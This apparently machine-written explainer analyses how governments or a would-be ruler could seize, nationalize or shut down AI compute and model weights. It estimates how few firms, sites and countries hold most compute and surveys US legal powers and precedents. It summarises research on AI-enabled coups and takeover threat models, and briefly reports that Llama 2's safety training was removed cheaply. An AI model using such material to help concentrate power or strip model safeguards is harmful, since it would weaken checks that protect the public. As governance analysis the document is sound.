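# Seizure, Nationalization and Shutdown of Independent AI Computing Power and Model Weights

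## Independent compute and why losing it matters

Artificial intelligence runs on physical machines, and a government can take those machines from their owners, switch them off or forbid their use. It can also target the finished models, which are files. Such measures often serve ordinary ends such as national security or public safety. They could also serve a ruler or faction that wants entrenchment, meaning a hold on power that elections, courts, protest or rivals can no longer end. People who study AI governance worry about this because AI may become a large source of power in its own right. If a ruler controlled nearly all of it, society might have no practical way to undo the seizure of power.

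### Compute, weights and models

In the AI industry, "compute" means the chips, servers, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. Most current models are artificial neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. To train a model, a developer feeds it huge amounts of text, images or other data, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the output improves. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

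Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of the finished model, which is called inference, may take only a few dozen. Most AI compute still goes to inference because popular services run so many copies at once.

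Anyone with a model's weights and a modest number of chips can run the model, no matter who paid to train it. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can change it and run it on hardware the developer never sees. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

Independent compute is compute that its holder can keep using even if those in power object. A start-up that rents chips from Amazon could keep using them only as long as Amazon resisted the government, because whoever physically possesses a chip can shut everyone else out, if necessary by unplugging it. Most AI developers rent from a handful of cloud companies. Amazon itself is more independent, since it owns the machines and can afford to go to court, but its data centers need power from the grid and the police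 can reach them. A newspaper that runs an open-weight model on servers in its own basement may be more independent still, though with a weaker model.

Compute is independent only in relation to a particular party, such as a company or a government. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) counts the United States National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC as a third way of holding compute, between the market and the state. Both are publicly funded, so a researcher who uses them is independent of the big technology firms but less independent of the government that funds them. Location also affects independence. In November 2026 President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, citing the danger of Chinese control. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* reported that no policy had followed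 and that Trump had not discussed the idea with officials. If it became policy, more of these companies' compute would be within reach of one government.

Whether a government can seize a company's computing power also seldom has a yes-or-no answer. A company that can litigate for a year before handing over its machines can use them during that year, which may be long enough to matter politically.

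### The argument from exclusive access

Concern about losing independent compute starts from the claim that advanced AI adds to the power of whoever has it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Such a system is software, so its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. They think that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of copies, all working around the clock. If so, power depends on the amount of compute as well as the quality of the model. They also say that the danger depends on systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when they wrote.

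Powerful AI makes it easier for a small group to take control of a country when that group has exclusive access to it. If everyone had the same systems, Forethought argues, different actors "could keep each other in check", and a takeover would still be hard. A gap in access can open between AI projects if costs rise, AI begins to speed up its own development, or a government merges the projects into one. It can also open within a project if a few executives or officials demand unrestricted use of the best models while AI replaces the staff who would otherwise have had access. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, add that control of AI systems can be "seized using policy, force or coercion".

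Some checks on power depend on compute more than others. Rival AI projects are the clearest case, because projects of similar strength can use their systems to monitor one another's, while a single project far in the lead would be the only body competent to audit itself. Researchers depend on compute almost as heavily. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems, so they keep their formal academic freedom but lack the means to investigate. Courts and journalists depend on compute less, since they work today without frontier models. But a government with a vast AI workforce could search the constitution for loopholes and pick opponents to prosecute faster than judges, defense lawyers and reporters working at human speed could keep up. Forethought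 therefore wants developers to share even dangerous capabilities with auditors and with both the executive and the legislature, and to give journalists information where that is safe.

The last step in the argument, from losing checks on power to losing the ability to restore them, needs more support than it usually gets. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration of power does not by itself prove that disempowerment will be permanent, and that anyone who predicts this has to explain why the mechanisms of correction fail. For compute, one plausible reason is that several of those mechanisms would themselves run on it, so seizing it weakens them directly. Another is that compute is slow to replace. Sastry and colleagues write that a large data center can cost up to several billion dollars and requires a complex process of permits and power allocation, and that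 even very rich companies wait months or years for large chip orders. To rebuild, an opposition that had lost its data centers would also need planning permission from the government it opposes.

Nobody seems to have measured how much independent compute would be enough. A given level of capability gets cheaper each year, while the frontier gets more expensive. An older open-weight model on modest hardware may be enough to sift a leaked archive or draft a thousand legal appeals. The opposition would need capability close to the government's own to find a hidden loyalty in the government's newest systems or to keep government hackers out. The route back is fairly robust if it relies mostly on sifting and drafting, because small holdings are numerous and easy to hide, but it depends on a few very large sites if auditing and cyber defense matter more.

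### Four properties that serve two masters

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. It is detectable because a large AI cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, draws up to dozens of megawatts and fills a building the size of several football fields, although an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. It is excludable because a chip busy with one person's work cannot do another's, and whoever holds the chip decides who can use it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depends on.

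Their purpose was to show how a regulator could keep AI safe. Each property is equally useful to someone with worse intentions.

| Property | Use to a safety regulator | Use to a would-be entrencher |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Finds a company that is secretly training a dangerous model | Finds the clusters of opponents and universities |
| Excludability | Cuts off a developer that ignores safety rules | Cuts off a party, a newspaper or a disloyal company |
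| Quantifiability | Sets a threshold that spares small users | Caps everyone else below its own level, and ranks holders by size to decide whom to take first |
| Supply chain concentration | Tracks new chips with the help of a few suppliers | Leans on the same suppliers so that nobody can replace what they lost |

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance is a "double-edged sword" that can entrench authoritarian regimes, and they recommend that controls exclude consumer-scale hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further, describing the tensions as structural and arguing that better engineering cannot resolve them. The risks it identifies include the suppression of academic and open-source research and the misuse of chip registries by corrupt policymakers.

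There is still a case for building such controls. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states which cannot locate, consolidate and monitor AI hardware will lose the option of restraining dangerous AI. Anyone who takes that danger seriously has to want some of the same controls as someone trying to entrench their own power, and a registry that one government builds for safety passes intact to its successor. Whether the controls serve safety or entrenchment depends on motive and legal safeguards, not on the hardware.

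Model weights are harder to detect and control than chips. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. Copies take up little space and look like any other large file, so a government that can seize every big data center in the country may still fail to find every copy of a model. However, a copy is of limited use without chips.

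### Four ways of losing independent compute

A government can eliminate independent compute by transferring its ownership, denying service, banning its use or erasing model weights. These methods differ in whom the government has to control and in what the holder has left afterwards.

In a transfer of ownership, the state or a friendly buyer acquires the company, the data center or the chips. Nationalization does this openly. A forced sale looks like an ordinary deal, but the state uses pressure to influence the price or the choice of buyer. Transfer is the only one of these methods that by itself adds to the ruler's computing power as well as reducing the old owner's. It also takes the most effort, because the new owner needs engineers who will keep the machines running.

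In a denial of service, a cloud company, software supplier or AI developer withdraws its product, often cutting the customer off within hours. A government needs only the provider to comply and doesn't have to act against the customer directly. Sometimes the provider acts without being asked. A cutoff is easy to reverse in principle, but restoring service may not undo the harm to a customer that has lost its data or been cut off during an election.

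A prohibition of use lets the holder keep its machines but makes it illegal to run them for certain purposes or without a license. Export controls extend the same idea across borders by forbidding the transfer of technology abroad or requiring a license for it. Their effect depends on enforcement, and so on how easily inspectors can detect the activity.

An order to erase model weights targets the file and leaves the chips intact. If the government erases the only copy, the holder has to pay for the whole training run again, but the order fails if another copy survives elsewhere.

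A determined government would probably combine them, for instance by banning unlicensed training and then telling cloud companies to drop whoever lacks a license.

### Objections

The case for protecting independent compute gets stronger as automation advances. Opposition movements brought down governments long before AI existed, because even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and regimes fall when enough of these people refuse to cooperate. Forethought argues that AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person, after which a strike or a mutiny would lose much of its force. Stead and Hobbs call this "human redundancy" and list it among the mechanisms that make a concentration of power permanent. If it happens, an opposition may need AI of its own. While armies and ministries still run on people, though, an opposition probably loses more when it loses the press,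 the courts or the right to assemble than when it loses its data centers. Someone who doubts that automation will go so far can reasonably give less weight to protecting independent compute.

Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so one objection is that independent compute has already been lost without any seizure. This is largely right for a university or a small newspaper, which had little independent compute to lose. But the three companies still make decisions separately, since they compete for customers, answer to different shareholders and can each sue the government. Merging them under the ruler would end that independence. Private concentration also makes a seizure easier because there are fewer companies to take over, so the objection is partly a reason for more concern. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes competing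 open, public and private lines of AI development, so that states and citizens do not depend entirely on corporate systems.

The strongest objection is that private owners may side with the ruler, or want to be the ruler. Forethought ranks the heads of AI projects among the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup. Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a technology this dangerous cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety and security.

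Recent events give the objection some support. On November 23, 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, days after it turned down his offer to return. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the board relied on input from senior levels of the US government in concluding that his return posed no national security risk. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The president swayed a decision about who runs the dominant supplier of AI chips without seizing anything. This was hardly entrenchment, because Democrats had just won control of Congress and promised to investigate, and senior Republicans also criticized the move, according to The Standard's *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with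 flex on Nvidia CEO*.

Independence requires only that owners be able to refuse, and the chance of a refusal grows with their number. If each of *n* owners decides separately and would refuse an improper order with probability *q*, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* set at 0.3 for illustration, that is 30% for a single owner and about 83% for five. Nationalization reduces *n* to one and makes the ruler the owner, which is why Forethought advises against centralizing AI development unless other risks require it. The argument's weak point is its assumption that owners decide separately. Five companies that buy chips from the same supplier and depend on the same government contracts may all give way at the same time, in which case they offer little more protection than one.

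## How many firms and facilities a seizure would have to capture

A government that wanted most of the world's AI compute could seize the companies that own it or the buildings that hold it, and there are far fewer companies than buildings. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip ownership from sales data and company accounts, and tracks large data centers with satellite images and permits.

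### Who owns the chips

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. That was roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Under this measure, a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

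Private ownership on this scale is recent. Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. According to the summary reprinted by Human Progress, companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025. The hardware cost of the leading machines doubled every year over that period, which few public bodies could match. Such datasets cover only part of the total. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI* reports Epoch's estimate that its database of chip clusters covers 10 to 20 percent of world performance.

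The ownership figures cover far more of the market, but they also have gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer, simplifies joint ventures, and does not record which country a chip is in. It also counts some chips that have left the factory but are not yet running. It groups smaller owners into a residual category that nobody has fully broken down.

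### Counting owners

One way to measure concentration is to rank the owners by share and count how many of the largest it takes for their combined share to pass a chosen threshold *T*. If the shares in descending order are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, then *k*(*T*) is the smallest *k* for which *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ is greater than *T*. A low *k*(*T*) means a seizure would have to target few owners.

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for the five hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI chips), and xAI, a developer now part of SpaceX. The shares below assume a world total of 20 million units.

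| Owner | Units at end of 2025 (millions) | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 55.0% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 66.3% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 71.3% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 75.5% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 78.3% |

Three companies together pass 50 percent. Their combined share of 55 percent is lower than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs give for the same three, but the count of three is fairly robust. It holds at both ends of Epoch's range for Google-designed chips, which is 3.1 to 4.5 million units.

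To reach 80 percent, the ruler needs 16 million units, about 350,000 more than the seven companies in the table have. No other Western neocloud seems large enough to fill the gap on its own, because CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. A large Chinese company might fill it, which would make *k* eight. Otherwise, *k* is probably nine or ten.

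Reaching 95 percent would require capturing many more owners. Suppose the ruler also takes Tesla, which reported 120,000 units in September 2025, every company in China (counted generously as one owner with 1 million), and the 15 neoclouds behind CoreWeave, at their combined upper limit of 0.85 million. That brings the total to 24 owners and 17.6 million units, or 88 percent. Passing 95 percent would take another 1.4 million units. At 57,000 units each, the most that those 15 neoclouds can average, that means 25 more owners. So *k*(95%) is around 50, and higher if the remaining owners are smaller than that.

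A ruler normally governs one country, though, so the owners that matter for entrenchment at home are those within the ruler's reach. The seven companies in the table and Tesla are all American, and together they own about 15.8 million units. Google and Microsoft hold 54 percent of that total, the four largest owners hold 84 percent and the six largest hold 96 percent. If smaller American cloud companies own another 0.85 million units, it takes two, five and nine companies to reach roughly the same shares. An American president who could force nine companies to comply would therefore control nearly all the compute that American companies own.

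### Counting buildings

By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (power capacity for computing hardware). The five largest were Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 megawatts), New Carlisle in Indiana (1,037), Stargate Abilene in Texas (824), Meta's Prometheus (676) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636). Together they had 4,419 megawatts, or 28 percent of the tracked power.

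The five sites have five different owners. Google has the most compute of any company in the world, but it spreads that compute over many places and owns none of the five. A ruler could therefore capture all five sites without capturing any Google facility.

The ruler would need to seize between 11 and 34 sites to capture half of the tracked power. Half is 7,850 megawatts, which is 3,431 more than the top five sites account for. No other site exceeds 636 megawatts, so the ruler would need at least six more. The other 94 sites average 120 megawatts, so the largest 29 of them would be enough even if all 94 were the same size. The same reasoning gives 18 to 73 sites for 80 percent of the power and 22 to 93 for 95 percent.

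Those are shares of the tracked power only. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September 2026 the database held 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute, so capturing all of them would have given the ruler less than half. If untracked sites were as large as the average tracked one, reaching half would take another 12, or about 100 sites in total. Most untracked sites are probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) sets the threshold for inclusion at roughly 100 megawatts, or lower outside the United States, and warns that smaller sites are harder to find. Passing 80 or 95 percent of global compute could easily take several hundred sites.

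The figures for individual sites are also uncertain. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its ranking of sites changes quickly, and on November 6 it listed Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts.

### Counting countries, and the threat to ban foreign sites

Very few countries host most of the world's AI computing power. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, write that the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, put the United States and China together at about 90 percent, which would leave China about 15 percent if the US share is 75 percent. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a chart of Epoch's cluster data, shows 77.6 percent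 for the United States and 10.8 percent for China.

China's share is two or three times higher in the cluster data than in the ownership data. Smuggling may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million units of Nvidia compute reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, and counting those would raise China's share in the ownership data from about 5 percent to between 6.5 and 13 percent. The cluster data is also a small sample that may overrepresent some countries.

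Based on the 75 and 15 percent figures, *k* is one country for 50 percent and two for 80 percent. For 95 percent it is at least four, because adding the European Union to the first two, even as a single jurisdiction, would not bring the total to 95 percent.

On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad, which is directly relevant to how many firms and facilities a seizure would have to capture. No rule existed when he spoke, and the Associated Press (2026) reported that he gave no details. He went further about Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland, saying his administration was "not allowing that to happen," according to a BBC report that TechRadar relayed. Meta and Anthropic had plans to build in Canada.

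About 10 percent of the world's compute is outside both the United States and China. If American companies own more than half of that, and such a rule moved it to the United States, the United States alone would have more than 80 percent of the world's compute, and the United States and China together would have more than 95 percent. The number of countries needed to reach the 80 percent threshold would fall from two to one, and the number needed to reach 95 percent would fall from at least four to two. The lowest threshold would still take one country.

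The real shift might well be smaller. Nvidia earned 15 percent of its 2025 data center revenue from "sovereign AI" projects, which mostly belong to companies outside the United States that an American tax would not reach. European customers might also move to local suppliers, which would bring the American share back down. A rule on new construction could still quickly change where compute is located, because most of the compute that will exist in two years has not been built yet.

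Location has a more certain effect on who physically controls a data center. The US government can pressure an American company that runs a data center in Finland, but Finnish police control the road to the building. If an American ruler ordered the company to cut off its Finnish customers, Finland could take over the site and try to keep it running, which it could not do with a data center in Texas.

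### Why a few companies can stand in for hundreds of buildings

Cloud companies manage their data centers through central software. An administrator at headquarters can close a customer's account, stop a job or lock out local staff at many sites in a few minutes, so a ruler who controls the headquarters doesn't need to send soldiers to each building. A company can also cut off its models centrally. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Anthropic disabled two models for every user in the world in June 2026, after a US export directive.

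Seizing the hardware owners' chips would also take the computing power that most of the leading AI developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, although Epoch AI now also lists Anthropic as the user of xAI's Colossus 1. The seven companies in the table above therefore supply nearly all the compute of the five best-resourced American developers, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta.

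Seizing only the developers would achieve much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all five developers together probably used under half. Much of the rest runs tasks such as choosing advertisements and recommending videos, but its owners could repurpose it.

A ruler could take control of new chips instead of seizing existing machines. Epoch estimates that global AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, according to Tech Jack Solutions. If that pace continued and every new chip went to the ruler, the ruler would hold half of all compute after seven months, 80 percent after about 16 and 95 percent after about 30. The ruler would need the cooperation of very few suppliers, because one Taiwanese company makes most advanced chips. Controlling Nvidia alone would not be enough, because Google designs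 its own chips, which make up almost 4 million of its 5 million units.

Officials can also use electricity to put pressure on companies, though it works more slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that getting power quickly matters more to a data center's profits than tariffs or electricity prices. In their model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. An official who can delay a grid connection can therefore hurt a disloyal company badly without seizing anything, and can reward a loyal one without spending public money. Companies that generate power on site are less exposed, though they still need permits and usually fuel from outside.

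### What raises the cost

Seizing so few companies would be enough only if they kept working, and their engineers might refuse to. A data center needs technicians to replace failed parts, and a frontier developer depends on a fairly small group of researchers who could resign or work slowly. Refusal would be a bigger obstacle for a ruler who wants to train new models than for one who only wants to switch off other people's, because a training run takes many skilled people over months, while closing accounts takes a few compliant administrators. Automation would weaken this obstacle along with the others.

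Sabotage is a cruder form of resistance. An insider could erase the keys that decrypt stored data, and an outsider could attack the cooling or the power supply. The war between the United States and Iran showed how exposed large sites are. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Iran's military publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, and they cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Sabotage reduces the ruler's gain, but the opposition can't use a wrecked data center either, so sabotage preserves independent compute only if the threat of it deters the seizure.

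Lenders and co-owners also make a seizure harder. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and some companies have pledged data centers as collateral for loans. A seizure would set the ruler against banks and funds as well as a technology company, and some of them are foreign and could sue abroad.

Customers' own machines would be the hardest to seize. Data centers on companies' own premises hold 32 percent of all data center capacity, down from 56 percent in 2018, and Synergy Research Group forecasts that their share will fall to 19 percent by 2031, according to Network World. Those figures, also from Synergy, cover all computing, and most of the equipment is probably poorly suited to AI. Still, a ruler who wanted these machines would have to find out which hospitals, banks, factories and universities had useful chips, then deal with thousands of them one at a time.

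### What would be left, and whether it could compete

If a seizure had captured 95 percent of the compute that existed at the end of 2025, about 1 million units would have remained outside it. That is almost twice what xAI owned at the time, when it was training frontier models, so the remainder would have been enough in total for a serious developer.

The computing power that escaped a seizure would be hard to use because it would be scattered. The neoclouds smaller than CoreWeave average at most 57,000 units each, while the largest single site already had 80,000 in August 2024. Dozens of owners with different chips would have to train one model together over ordinary internet links, probably while the government was looking for them. Training a smaller model at one site is more realistic, and running a copied model takes far less hardware than either.

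Chinese developers provide the best evidence that a small share of compute can produce a strong model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months, and Chinese companies now lead in publishing such models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize British and American government tests in which models had to complete 32 steps to attack a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results reflect the models' full ability rather than what ordinary customers get.

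An opposition with 5 percent of the world's compute could not count on doing as well as China's developers, who have their government's support. Some of them have smuggled chips or rent American ones abroad, so their real share of compute is larger than the official figure. They can also learn from the models and research that their rivals release, which a ruler trying to entrench their power would presumably keep secret.

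The opposition's share of computing power would also shrink over time, even without further seizures. If world capacity kept doubling every seven months and all the new chips went to the ruler, a 5 percent share would fall to 1.25 percent in 14 months.

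## Legal powers to seize private industry, from steel mills to AI companies

A president who told nine technology companies to hand over their data centers would need their lawyers, engineers and lenders to cooperate, and most of them would want to see a law authorizing the seizure. American courts have only once directly tested whether a president can seize private industry without such a law, after President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952.

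### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, the United States was fighting in Korea and the steelworkers' union was about to begin a nationwide strike. President Truman issued Executive Order 10340 on April 8, according to Longhouse's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952)*. The order directed Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over and operate most of the country's steel mills. The government's defense was that a stoppage would have caused a national catastrophe, according to Black's (1952) summary in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

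Very little changed inside the mills. Sawyer made each company's president the operating manager for the United States, the same people made the steel, and the companies went on collecting and spending money in their own names. The companies feared that Sawyer would raise wages over their objections. When the Supreme Court took the case in May, it barred him from changing the terms of employment unless the companies and the union agreed. A seized data center might look much the same from outside, with the same engineers working while an official decided whose computing jobs ran on the chips.

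The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to settle labor disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but decided against it. Black also wrote that Truman's role as commander in chief did not give him the power to seize factories at home.

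Lower courts and later presidents have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* describes as a framework of three categories. A president who acts with Congress's authorization has the most power. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events. If he acts against the will of Congress, he can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had chosen other methods for dealing with strikes.

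The ruling protects owners less than its result suggests. Only Black and Justice William O. Douglas insisted that a president always needs specific authority to seize private property, according to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*. The other four justices in the majority took differing views of emergency power, and the three dissenters thought the emergency justified Truman's seizure. Congress debated and rejected a power to seize plants in 1947, but it has never done so for AI companies. A president facing an AI emergency could therefore argue that, unlike Truman, he was in Jackson's twilight zone.

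Truman returned the mills on the day of the ruling, after holding them for 55 days. The workers walked out at once and stayed out for 53 days. Returning the mills more or less restored the owners' earlier position, because the government could not keep a copy of a steel mill. Officials who controlled an AI developer for 55 days could copy its model weights in the first week, and a court that later ordered them to leave would have trouble making sure they kept no copy.

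### Takeovers that Congress authorized

During the First World War, Congress approved government takeovers far larger than a seizure of steel mills. A 1916 law let the president take possession of transport systems in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it to take control of the railroads at the end of 1917. Congress then based the owners' compensation on their average earnings over three earlier years and set a deadline for returning the railroads after the peace. The government returned them on March 1, 1920, after 26 months. A joint resolution of July 1918 let the president take over telegraph and telephone companies too, and the Post Office supervised them for a year. The Supreme Court upheld both takeovers in 1919.

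These were large seizures of infrastructure, including the main means of fast communication at the time, and they ended on schedule. Congress had written into the law when they would end, and it remained able to enforce that limit. A ruler who already controlled the legislature could get the same authorization, with less assurance that the seizure would end.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had no end date. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the sole owner of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly every plant that could produce it. The act banned patents on atomic weapons and restricted information about them no matter who had discovered it. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own reactors under license, and in 1964 it let them own nuclear fuel.

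This monopoly involved very little seizure, though people who want the state to own advanced AI often cite it. The government had paid for the wartime bomb program and already owned its main plants, so the act mostly kept private companies out of an industry that did not yet exist. In AI, by contrast, private companies built the data centers and trained the models, so a similar law would have to take hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of property from them.

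### Powers that could reach a data center today

No American statute plainly allows a president to nationalize an AI company. Several allow lesser measures, and they differ in what officials could do with a data center or a set of model weights.

| Power | Priority orders | Blocking or closure | Temporary control | Permanent taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Foreign acquisitions only | Disputed | No |
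| Selective Service law | Yes, for military supplies | No | Yes, if a company refuses an order | No |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | No | Yes, where a foreigner has an interest | No | Only foreign property, after an attack or during hostilities |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Yes, for messages | Yes | Yes, with compensation | No |
| Eminent domain | No | No | Yes, with compensation | Yes, with compensation |

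The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. The remaining powers let the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. These powers expire unless Congress renews them. On a broad reading, officials could tell a cloud company which customers get its chips. A large enough order would use up a company's independent compute without the government seizing anything. Lawyers who read the act narrowly point to Commerce Department rules that let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Lawyers disagree about whether a model with its safeguards removed is a new product or an existing one on different terms. The question became urgent in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to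 use the act against Anthropic.

A less familiar provision, in the Selective Service law, comes closer to what Truman did. It lets the president place an order for supplies that Congress has authorized for the armed forces and, if the manufacturer refuses, take over the plant and run it to fill that order. Congress passed the provision in 1948, and Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not met its conditions. It covers "articles or materials" from a "plant, mine, or other facility", and a court would have to decide whether a data center's output fits that description.

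Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes substantially from abroad can freeze any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, by blocking transactions in it. Courts have read "interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, reasoning that foreigners could be the real beneficiaries of its money. Many data centers have foreign lenders or co-owners, which might give a president grounds to freeze those centers. The act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A publisher of open weights could claim the same protection, though the government would probably answer that weights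 are a working tool rather than informational material.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication, or have a government department use them, if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. For radio stations, proclaiming a national emergency is enough. The statute's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services "incidental" to transmission, so it probably covers the cables and switches that connect a data center to its customers. The definition is much harder to stretch to chips that are training a model. An official who only wants to stop a service may not need authority over the chips, though, because customers have little use for a data center they can't connect to.

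Eminent domain is the only power in the table that could permanently transfer an American company's property to the state. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation and a public use, which the Supreme Court interprets broadly. Officials also need authority from Congress, but once they have it they can move fast. Under a procedure used mainly for land, the government gets title as soon as it files a declaration and deposits its estimate of the price, and any dispute over the price comes afterwards. The Court has treated trade secrets as property that the government must pay for, and model weights would probably qualify.

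Price is the main obstacle. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, so buying that one company at fair value would have cost nearly as much as a year's US military spending. Even a temporary seizure requires compensation. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay a mining company about $2,200 for losses the government had caused while it held the mine during the Second World War. A government that wanted a lower price could first damage the company through investigations, lost contracts or export restrictions. Judges try to ignore any fall in value caused by the taking itself, but it would be hard to prove that earlier, outwardly ordinary regulation was part of the same plan.

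### Nexperia: control without ownership

The Dutch government's intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia shows how much control a democracy can take over a company without buying it. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, so the case is relevant to AI as an example of legal method. On September 30, 2025, the minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* adds that the order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year. The minister's stated reason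 was that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production capacity, money and technology to a foreign company he owned.

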